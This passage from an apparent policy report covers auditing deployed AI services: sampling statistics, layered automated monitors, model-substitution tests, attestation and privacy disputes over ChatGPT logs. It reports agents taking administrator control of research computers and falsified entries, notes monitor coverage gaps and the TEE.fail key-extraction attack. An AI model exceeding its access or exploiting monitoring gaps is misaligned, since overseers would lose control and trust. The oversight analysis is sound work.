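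Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized these terms. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and objected that a model involved in the incident had analysed the evidence, arguing that this method would fail completely if models really were conspiring. Another wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the same people next time. This critic praised the investigators' work but wanted a law that would give investigators access after serious incidents, like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate, and that a limited outside report was much better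 than having only the company's own.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from admitting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating the redactions. They still stand by their conclusions, and they consider early access to unredacted transcripts a precedent worth having. METR took no payment apart from the credits. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had also been urging AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

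The report is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not always use its control to protect its image. It corrected the public account of the motive, disclosed the falsified entries, and described how incomplete OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had been. The restriction on scope did more harm than the redactions. Between 13 and 19 July, agents went on to gain administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers. This may be the most serious part of the affair, and the outside investigation provides no check on OpenAI's account of those days.

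A monitoring condition could avoid much of this dispute by setting the terms before an incident. The investigators would choose the dates and the questions, the company could remove only defined categories of information, and a third party would rule on disagreements. The condition could also require the test that exposed the gap in the first 285 transcripts. In that test, an outsider picks events at random from one record and the company has to find them in another.

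## How much of a deployed service can be audited?

Three people could not read the 1,300 transcripts of the July incident in six days, and a popular AI service handles far more text than that every day. An auditor can read a small sample or use software to scan everything. The better choice depends mostly on how rare the failures are.

### What a service handles in a day

ChatGPT's users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. The service then had just over 700 million weekly users. By late July 2026 it was approaching one billion, according to the software vendor Panto. If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the daily total is roughly

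2.5 billion × (1,000 million ÷ 700 million) ≈ 3.6 billion

The real number could well be higher. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

Other companies' software reaches OpenAI's models through an interface called an API, which handled 15 billion tokens a minute in 2026, by Panto's figures. Searchlab (2026) gives the figure for October 2025 as 6 billion. Over a whole day, the newer rate comes to

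15 billion × 1,440 minutes = 21.6 trillion tokens

Google reported processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its AI products in October 2025, or about 43 trillion a day. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* warns that this number mostly reflects computing effort rather than real use. The same caution applies to the API figure, because a harness typically sends the model the whole conversation again after every tool call. One paragraph may therefore be counted dozens of times, though an auditor needs to store it only once.

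### Storing is cheap and reading is not

The cost of keeping all this text can be roughly estimated by assuming four bytes per token, retention for the AI Act's minimum of six months, and storage at $20 per terabyte per month.

21.6 trillion tokens × 4 bytes ≈ 86 terabytes a day

86 terabytes × 183 days ≈ 15,800 terabytes

15,800 terabytes × $20 ≈ $316,000 a month

Panto puts OpenAI's revenue at $2 billion a month, so storage would cost less than 0.02% of revenue. Images, audio, search indexes and a second writer's copy would add to the bill, but even a bill ten times as large would stay below 0.2%. A large provider can't credibly cite the price of storage as an objection to a logging duty.

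Reading costs far more. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, people would need

21.6 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.1 billion hours

to read one day of API traffic once. That is a full working day for 135 million people.

At $0.10 to $1 per million tokens, an AI reviewer could read the same text for $2.2 million to $21.6 million a day. Over a month, that is 3% to 32% of OpenAI's monthly revenue. These prices are only illustrative, and a provider using its own model would pay less than a customer. But they cover a single quick reading, whereas the AI analysis of the July incident cost about $300 per transcript.

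### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day, and one in a million contains a serious failure, such as an agent emailing one customer's file to another. The service then has 100 serious failures a day. If an auditor picks n conversations at random and p is the failure rate, the chance of picking no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs

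(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p is one in a million, the sample has to contain three million conversations.

Reading three million records at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for more than 31,000 people. Those reviewers would expect to find three of the day's 100 failures.

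| Failure rate | Failures a day | Random sample needed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 3,000,000 | 250,000 |

By the same rule, an auditor who reads 3,000 random conversations and finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. This service could still fail almost 100,000 times a day, so a clean report needs to state the sample size.

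The formula does not include total traffic, so a service ten times as large does not need a larger sample to detect the same failure rate. The auditor can also spread the reading over a month if the service does not change during that time. This would take about 1,040 full-time readers. A large company could hire that many, but few regulators could.

Readers miss some failures. If they recognise only a share d of those they see, the sample has to grow to 3 ÷ (p × d), which is six million conversations at d = 0.5. Measuring how often failures happen also takes much more reading than finding one. An estimate based on k failures has a typical relative error of about 1 ÷ √k, so an error of 10% requires 100 failures, which here means reading the whole day's traffic.

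Auditors can detect common failures with small samples. If 5% of our lender's notices gave a false reason, a random sample of 60 would probably include at least one. The draft rule requires a larger sample of 300 because the sample must also distinguish an acceptable error rate from an unacceptable one.

### Choosing where to look

An auditor who knows something about where failures occur can do much better than a random sample. Suppose a simple program marks 1% of the conversations as risky, perhaps because the agent sent a file outside the company or met an error and carried on. If that 1% contains 80 of the 100 failures, the failure rate within it is

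80 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00008

and the rule of three gives a sample of 37,500. Reading it takes 3,125 hours instead of 250,000, an 80-fold saving. The saving equals the share of failures in the risky group divided by that group's share of the traffic, here 0.80 ÷ 0.01. If the program's marks have nothing to do with real failures, both shares are the same and the auditor gains nothing.

OpenAI uses a method called LASER to choose which data its safety evaluations examine. It combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful examples. A company can run this kind of search over more text than any outside auditor could, so the company also decides what counts as risky.

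Risk-based sampling has a serious weakness, because it targets only the kinds of failure that somebody already suspected. The other 20 failures in the example are scattered among 99 million unmarked conversations, and finding one of them would take a random sample of about 15 million. If our lender's agent applied a stricter limit in some districts, no single conversation would look risky, and the program would mark none of them. An auditor should therefore always spend part of the budget on a purely random sample, even though it will rarely find anything.

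Small random samples work well for studying common behaviour, but they can easily miss rare failures. To show what people usually do, OpenAI's usage study followed 0.1% of a group of users and had a classifier sort their messages into 53 categories. On our example service, a random 0.1% of a day's conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including any of that day's 100 failures.

### When software reads everything

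Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 100 million conversations, catches 99% of failures, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the conversations without failures. That would be excellent performance.

True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

About one alarm in 1,000 is real. Harmless conversations outnumber failures by a million to one, so even the reviewer's tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. At five minutes each, a day's alarms would take people about 8,300 hours to check. Checking alarms is still much better than random sampling, which took 30 times as long to find three failures.

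A second review stage can remove most of the false alarms. It checks only the flagged conversations, about 0.1% of the traffic, so a slow and expensive method is practical. Even if it costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first stage, it adds only 10% to the total cost. The table shows one day's results for several versions of the second stage.

| Second stage | True alarms left | False alarms left | Hours of human checking |
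|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100,000 | 8,340 |
| As accurate as the first, with unrelated mistakes | 98 | 100 | 17 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly keeps 1% | 94 | 1,000 | 91 |
| As accurate as the first, but repeats half of its false alarms | 98 | 50,050 | 4,180 |

The last row is the most worrying because two copies of the same model, or two models trained on similar text, may well misread the same conversations. If a customer writes a crime novel with an agent's help, both stages might mistake the plot for a real plan to commit a crime. A second stage therefore helps most when it has different evidence from the first, such as the tool calls or a second writer's record.

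Confirming that the reviewer catches 99% of failures is harder. The reviewer misses one failure a day in 100 million conversations. By the rule of three, an auditor would have to check about 300 million unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one such failure, so an auditor can't practically measure the miss rate on real traffic.

Planting failures takes much less work. The auditor writes 300 conversations that contain known failures, mixes them into the traffic and counts how many the reviewer flags. If a regulator allowed eight misses, the same limit as in the lender's draft rule, a reviewer that misses 5% of such failures would rarely pass, while one that misses 1% almost always would. The result applies only to failures that resemble the planted ones, so the auditor should base the planted failures on real incidents.

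### What providers report about their own review

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for monitoring the company's internal use of its models. Probes that read the model's activations form the lowest layer. Above them are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to the findings. Because the system monitors internal use, it is evidence that layered review is workable inside a company, but only indirect evidence about reviewing customers' conversations.

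OpenAI tests its internal monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. METR has also attacked the internal monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic to look for weaknesses. These tests can identify which attacks a monitor stops, but they cannot easily measure how many failures it misses in ordinary use.

Coverage is easier to measure than accuracy. Constantin (2026), in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, reports an outside estimate of how much agent traffic OpenAI's monitor could review: between 75% and 94% for the company's strongest models and 99.2% for its internal Codex coding agents. Coverage limits everything that follows it. A reviewer that catches 99% of the failures it reads, but reads only 75% of the traffic, catches

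0.99 × 0.75 ≈ 74%

of failures if they are spread evenly, and perhaps fewer if agents misbehave more often where nobody is watching. A monitoring condition should therefore require companies to report the share of traffic reviewed, the miss rate on planted failures and the false-alarm rate, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on another.

### METR's proposal and its 576 billion tokens a day

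In October 2026 METR published *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*. "Loss of control" here means AI systems acting in ways that their developers cannot stop or correct. The proposal would have independent assessors examine transcripts, and it gives a figure of about 400 million input tokens a minute for the AI analysis. METR and Redwood reached the same rate at OpenAI in August. Over a day, it comes to

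400 million × 1,440 minutes = 576 billion tokens

| Traffic | Tokens a day | Share that 576 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 6.7% |
| OpenAI's API, 2026 | 21.6 trillion | 2.7% |
| Google's AI products, October 2025 | 43 trillion | 1.3% |
| Example service, at 5,000 tokens per conversation | 0.5 trillion | All of it |

If 100 serious failures were spread through a day of OpenAI's API traffic, even a random 2.7% sample would have a 93% chance of containing at least one. At the prices assumed earlier, reading that sample would cost between $58,000 and $576,000 a day. That is a lot for a non-profit but not much for a company with revenue of $2 billion a month, which suggests that the company should supply the computing.

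However, the reading would have to be quick. The analysts of the July incident looked for twelve kinds of behaviour. If each kind needed its own pass through the text, reading 576 billion tokens would cover only 48 billion tokens of traffic, or 0.2% of a day on the API. An assessor with a staff of perhaps a few dozen people would also have to find the real failures among the software's alarms.

Comparing the proposal with customer traffic shows its scale, but loss of control is a different risk from a wrongly declined loan. The July agents were working inside OpenAI, so the most useful transcripts for auditing that risk may be those of a developer's own agents. There are fewer of these than customer transcripts, and they can be very long. At two million tokens each, 576 billion tokens a day would cover 288,000 transcripts.

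The proposal follows METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies shared raw reasoning traces. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they also gave access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information, but any of them could have left the pilot without public notice. METR needed relatively strong reasons to object to a redaction. It concluded that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

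Access has grown quickly since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An assessor with enough computing power to read everything may still be unable to show the public why its conclusions are right.

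Other assessors examine a company's tests instead of its traffic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the research group's staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. This is a sensible use of a small team. If the company's automated review will cover a million times more text than outsiders can, they learn more by checking the review than by reading a few extra conversations.

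### Why an audit expires

An audit describes the service as the auditor tested it, but the provider may later replace the model, the deployer may rewrite the instructions, and either may add a tool. Our lender could change which applicants it approves without changing the model, by lowering the debt limit in its credit policy from 40% to 35%.

These changes also combine. If the lender uses three model versions, four sets of instructions and two sets of tools in a year, it could run 24 different agents. An auditor who tested one has some evidence about the others, but nobody can say how much without testing them too.

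New models arrive quickly compared with the time an audit takes. GPT-5.6 launched broadly in July 2026, and OpenAI published its successor's system card in September. A six-week audit begun at launch would have been useful for only a few weeks before customers began moving to the next model.

The way people use a service can also change while its software stays the same. OpenAI found that users had tried twice as many kinds of task on ChatGPT six months after signing up. An auditor who tests a service on the tasks people give it in January might miss tasks they give it by July.

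Some failures appear only in real use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. An auditor relying on the old evaluations would have passed the model. The fix also made the earlier results out of date because it changed both the model and the tests.

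OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes between fixed tests for known risks, monitoring in use, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses the limits of each. In a fixed test, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This year's model could therefore score higher than last year's on the same test without being any better.

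A monitoring condition can keep an audit current by requiring new checks on set dates, after certain events, or both. METR assesses whole companies and plans to repeat its exercise periodically, regardless of when new models come out. That suits risks inside a developer. Events are a better trigger for the lender's agent. Any change to its model, instructions, tools or credit policy should prompt a short set of standard tests, and a large change should prompt a full audit. The lender already needs to log the version numbers that would reveal such changes.

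### Is the interface still serving the audited model?

The company reports its own version numbers, so it could name the audited version while serving a cheaper one. It could also do this by accident, for instance by installing software that rounds the model's numbers more coarsely to save memory. An outsider can look for this by comparing outputs.

Language models choose words partly at random, so one different answer proves nothing. The auditor has to send the same prompts many times to the interface and to a trusted copy of the audited model, then ask whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to some question a share p₁ of the time and the interface does so a share p₂ of the time. For an 80% chance of noticing the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly

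n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

answers from each. If p₁ is 0.70 and p₂ is 0.60, n is about 350. If p₂ is 0.65, n is about 1,370, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the work. Practical tests use many prompts and compare whole passages of text, but they have the same difficulty with small differences.

*Model Equality Testing*, a 2025 conference paper by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, presents a statistical test of whether a commercial interface's outputs match those of the original model. Of 31 interfaces offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, 11 produced outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's originals. A model's name on a price list is therefore weak evidence of what customers receive, although ordinary software differences can cause the same result without any cheating by the provider.

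*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a cheaper way to detect changes in a model. It uses the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word), which some APIs return. Requesting a single token many times and averaging its probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. A related 2026 paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, presents a method that works without access to these probabilities. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, because a slight change in the model can then change which one it chooses.

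These methods detect change, which is not always what an auditor wants to know. If the model is secret, the auditor has no trusted copy and can only compare the service's current answers with those collected during the audit. A difference shows that something has changed, but not whether the new version is worse.

A company that wants to deceive the auditor could send only 10% of requests to a cheaper model, rather than all of them. In the example above, the interface would then answer "yes" 69% of the time instead of 60%, and the auditor would need about 33,000 answers from each source instead of 350. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests of output text need many queries and fail against subtle substitutions. The company could also recognise the auditor's account and always serve it the audited model. Test requests should therefore come from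 ordinary paying accounts and look like customers' requests.

Cai and colleagues recommend hardware attestation instead. A processor with a protected area of memory computes a hash of the software and model loaded there and signs it with a key built into the chip. The auditor compares the hash with that of the audited model. If the same protected software also signs every response, a customer can check that a particular answer came from that model. Attestation needs much less computing than the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier. The hash must also cover the system instructions, because otherwise the company could change them without changing the hash.

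Attestation works only if nobody can extract the key. In October 2025, academic researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory, and used it to recover attestation keys from Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, they could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a stranger on the internet can't use it against a customer who rents a server, but an AI company that owns the data centre could use it to deceive an auditor. Guarding against a hostile operator would also require sealed machines or unannounced inspections.

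### Conditions that fit the scale

For the service with 100 million conversations a day, a regulator could require complete logs for at least six months and automated review of every conversation, as far as privacy law allows. With a mid-range second stage from the table, the company would need a dozen people to spend a total of about 91 hours a day on alarms. The auditor could plant 300 failures each quarter and read 3,000 random conversations each month. The reading would take 250 hours a month, which two full-time readers could manage.

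The same regulator could have someone compare the interface's outputs with those of the audited model every week, since a few thousand short requests cost very little. It could also require the standard tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

All this would catch most failures that somebody has thought to describe. It would also reveal an unknown kind of failure that affects more than about one conversation in 1,000, but not one that affects one in a million. No affordable amount of human reading could find failures that rare, so the public would probably learn of them from the people harmed. A regulator that wants to find them sooner needs a place for users to complain and logs that are kept long enough to check those complaints.

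## Who may see the records, and what happens to users' privacy?

A log detailed enough to settle a complaint can harm the people in it. Our lender's log contains each applicant's income, debts, address and date of birth, plus anything else the applicant typed, such as a remark about an illness or a divorce. It also contains the lender's credit policy, which competitors would like to read.

### How long should the lender keep each record?

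The GDPR limits logging in three ways. A company may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose, and must delete or anonymise the data when it no longer needs them. The AI Act does not override these rules, so the lender needs a reason for every field it keeps and for how long it keeps it. A workable plan could look like this:

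| Record | Reason for keeping it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record: case number, versions, facts used, outcome, approvals | Complaints and discrimination claims | Three years |
| Full input and output of the model, including documents | Reruns by the auditor | Six months, or until the auditor finishes that quarter's tests if later |
| Reasoning trace | Deciding what to test | Six months, with fewer people allowed to open it |
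| Questions to the website's interest-rate chatbot | Fixing faults | 30 days |
| Anything relevant to an open dispute | Evidence | Until the dispute ends |

Three years is an assumed figure for how long national law gives an applicant to sue. Once the full input is deleted, nobody can rerun the decision exactly, so an applicant who complains in month ten would have to rely on the decision record. The lender could reduce this problem by stating the deletion date in its letter and letting the applicant ask for a later one.

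The plan also needs a legal ground. From 2 December 2027, the lender can cite the AI Act's logging duty for the first six months of storage. Before that date, and for storage beyond six months, it would have to rely on financial law or on a legitimate interest, such as defending itself against claims. If an applicant asks the lender to erase their data in month two, it must delete any marketing data but can probably keep the decision record, because the GDPR makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims.

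Deletion seems to conflict with a hash chain, since removing one entry makes the chain fail its check. The lender can avoid this by chaining a hash of each entry instead of the entry itself:

c_i = H(r_i, e_i)

h_i = H(h_(i-1), c_i)

Here e_i is the entry and r_i is a long random number that the lender stores beside it. To delete the entry, the lender erases e_i and r_i but keeps c_i, and an auditor can still verify the chain. Without the random number, anyone could work out an income or postcode by hashing every plausible value until one matched. A second writer would have to delete its copy on the same schedule.

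### The order to stop deleting ChatGPT logs

A court can suspend any such plan, as OpenAI's users found in 2025. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023, alleging that it copied millions of articles to build ChatGPT. The newspaper wanted users' conversations as evidence that the chatbot reproduces those articles.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. By May the company still had not committed to doing so. On 13 May, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

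OpenAI (2025) replied the next day that the order made it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. Wang refused to reconsider, and in June the district judge, Sidney Stein, sided with her. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, which supported keeping the deleted chats.

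According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the ordinary API, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or API customers with contracts under which OpenAI stores nothing. Individuals therefore lost the control over deletion that large organisations kept.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the news organisations had named.

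The US order's exception for Europe avoided a real conflict with the GDPR. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a US order does not qualify. The GDPR's exception for legal claims might have helped OpenAI, however. A provider with customers in both the US and Europe could easily face the same conflict.

### Twenty million conversations

The next dispute was about who could read the logs. The plaintiffs first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 they asked for all 20 million, but OpenAI wanted to hand over only the relevant conversations.

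In its objection, OpenAI (2025) proposed searching the sample for particular terms and for runs of words that matched the plaintiffs' articles. By the plaintiffs' own estimate, between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this sense. In a sample of 20 million that comes to

20,000,000 × 0.00001 = 200

20,000,000 × 0.00006 = 1,200

so the plaintiffs would have received somewhere between 200 and 1,200 conversations. For the rest, OpenAI offered statistics from automatic classifiers. It also pointed out that the court had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure, though the Times was a party to the case and ChatGPT's users were not.

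The proposal was serious, and OpenAI complained that the orders against the company never mentioned it. Like all targeted sampling, though, it would miss some relevant material, because a search for matching words finds copied passages but not reworded ones. Wang also held that the other conversations mattered because they could support OpenAI's own defence by showing what people normally use ChatGPT for.

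Stein upheld the order for all 20 million logs on 5 January 2026. *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, gives his reasoning. He considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose telephone calls are secretly recorded, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He relied on three safeguards: the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits who may see the material.

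In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, which dated from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes her instruction that the two sides first agree on how to remove identifying details.

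On 9 July the News Plaintiffs (2026), the Times and its fellow publishers, asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, kept deleting them after the May 2025 order, and told the court that it could not search its logs when it already had tools to do so. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). On 2 November the court had still not ruled on the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

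If the allegation about search tools is right, the plaintiffs needed more than two years and a second, court-ordered interview of OpenAI's witness to learn what the company could do with its own records. A monitoring condition could prevent this by requiring the provider to declare in advance which logs it keeps, in what form, and what it can search. The form matters because OpenAI keeps logs searchable for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them. A rule that only required providers to keep logs for six months would let them use an archive that takes months to open.

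### Contracts under which the provider stores nothing

OpenAI does not log prompts or answers for business customers who have a Zero Data Retention agreement. The 2025 court order could not apply to these conversations because no record of them existed. OpenAI normally deletes other API customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days, but a court can order it to keep them longer.

This gives a business a strong reason to want such a contract. A hospital or a law firm may also owe its own clients confidentiality, and a thief who breaks into the provider's systems cannot steal records the provider did not keep. Willison expected the order to hurt OpenAI commercially, because paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order did not override.

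Under zero retention, the model provider keeps no record of its own, so an auditor loses one of the best sources for checking the customer's log. If a lender signs a zero-retention contract, its own log becomes the only record of what passed between its agent and the model. The provider also can't look back for misuse, so it has to do any checking while the model is answering.

The provider could still help verify the lender's log without storing the text of any call. It could return a signed receipt with each answer, like those in Figuera's proposal, and add the model version and a running number. The lender would file the receipt in its log. An auditor could then check that the lender had not altered the text, and a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing call. The provider would need to store only the latest number for each customer.

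A regulator could accept zero retention on these terms for a loan agent, because the deployer has its own duty to keep logs. Zero retention is harder to accept for a model that could help someone attack a computer network, because the customer might be the attacker and would then have no reason to keep an accurate log. For such a model, the regulator could require the provider to hold encrypted content for a short period and open it only after an alarm.

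### What can an auditor learn without reading everything?

Removing identifiers is the usual compromise, but the OpenAI case shows that it can remove too much for the records to be useful or too little to protect users. OpenAI's first version of the 20 million conversations, in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions, nearly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions five weeks later. Yet OpenAI had itself argued that removing names and numbers leaves private content behind, such as details of someone's finances or immigration status.

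The arithmetic is also unfavourable. Suppose a tool finds 99% of identifiers and each record contains twenty. If its misses are independent, the chance that it cleans a record completely is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

In a set of 20 million such records, about 3.6 million would still contain at least one identifier. Details that are harmless alone can also identify people when combined. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode single out 87% of people in the United States. An auditor who tests for discrimination by postcode needs a field that makes applicants easier to identify.

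Another approach is to encrypt the content of each entry with one key and the metadata (times, tool names, versions, outcomes) with another. An auditor with only the metadata key could check that a completed bureau query came before every decline without reading anyone's file, but could not check whether the stated reason was true. Metadata can also reveal private facts, such as that someone's agent contacted a cancer clinic.

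The content key can be split so that no one person can use it. In the simplest scheme, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The key is 7. The lender holds f(1) = 10, the auditor holds f(2) = 13 and the regulator holds f(3) = 16. Any two of them can draw the line and find the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. (Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around.) The auditor could open a file with the regulator's agreement even if the lender refused. The scheme gives no protection if two holders collude.

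A provider can also publish patterns of use without letting analysts read individual chats. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. That is accurate enough to show what people use a service for, but the minimum group size also hides failures that affect only a few people.

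With sealed computing, the auditor sends a program to the data instead of receiving the records. The program runs inside protected hardware, reads the full records and releases only agreed results, such as the number of declines that changed with the postcode. The auditor therefore can't investigate a surprising result by reading the case behind it. The results can also expose individuals. If one query counts the declined applicants in a village and another counts all of them except those born on a certain date, the difference may reveal one person's outcome. To prevent this, the operator has to limit the queries or add small random errors to the answers. The hardware can also be breached, as it was in the 2025 attack that extracted keys.

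The oldest compromise is a supervised reading room. For OpenAI's training data, the court approved a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops that OpenAI supplied. The News Plaintiffs say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, and that its engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, blames a settings change that the Times had requested and says the reviewers had saved their searches on a temporary drive. Whoever was at fault, this arrangement gives the company under investigation control of the investigators' tools. A regulator should run the room itself or appoint a neutral host.

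These methods work better together. For the lender, metadata could cover every decision, a sealed program could run the postcode test, and the auditor could read complete files only for the 300 declines in the quarterly sample.

### Who should see what

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that people should be able to trace an agent's important actions to the person who authorised them, and to contest them afterwards. They find few deployments that reliably allow this. A person cannot contest a record without seeing it, but does not need to see anyone else's. For the lender, the levels might be:

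| Who | What they can see | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Numbers of decisions, reversals and complaints; audit results with sample sizes | No individual records, and no groups small enough to identify someone |
| The applicant | Their own file, the reasons, and a list of the organisations that opened the file | Nothing about other applicants |
| The lender's staff | The cases they handle | No browsing, and no reasoning traces without a stated need |
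| An accredited auditor | Metadata for all decisions, and full files for a sample the auditor chooses | No copying, and a penalty for trying to identify people |
| The regulator | Any record relevant to an investigation, including names | A written reason for each request, and review by a court |

The system should log every time someone opens a file, preferably with a second party also recording the entries, since the lender could otherwise hide its own access. Auditors' accreditation should depend partly on their security, because an auditor who serves fifty lenders would hold files from all of them.

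### Claims of trade secrecy

A lender may have a fair objection to publishing its credit policy, since a competitor could copy it and applicants could tailor their forms to it. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case, C-203/22, the data protection authority or a court decides such objections by weighing the company's interest against the person's. A national law may not exclude trade secrets from access altogether, as Austrian law had in principle done.

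Suppose our lender refuses to tell an applicant about the 40% debt limit. The lender would have to show the authority its credit policy. The authority could make it disclose the limit, which the applicant needs to contest the decision, and let it withhold the rest. The lender no longer decides alone what to keep secret, but an applicant may wait months for an answer, and small authorities may lack staff who can judge whether a secret is worth protecting.

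Regulators face less of an obstacle, because the AI Act requires them to keep business secrets confidential. They can demand a high-risk system's source code only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. This order suits an agent built on a language model, because an investigator can usually learn more from the logs and test runs than from the code.

Secrecy can also keep the public from judging a dispute. The published version of the News Plaintiffs' motion blacks out much of the testimony about OpenAI's search tools, so readers can see the accusation but not most of the evidence for it. A condition for selling AI services could require a public summary of every withheld item, written or approved by someone other than the company.

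### Are compulsory logs a surveillance archive?

Civil-liberties groups object to keeping the archive at all, however well the company guards it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that retained chats could be exposed to later requests from police and private litigants. Ars Technica's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports her warning and the lawyer Jay Edelson's view that a data breach is the greatest risk to users. The OpenAI case supports McSherry's warning, since newspapers obtained millions of strangers' conversations for a copyright claim and Stein's reasoning gives people who confide in a chatbot less protection than people on a telephone.

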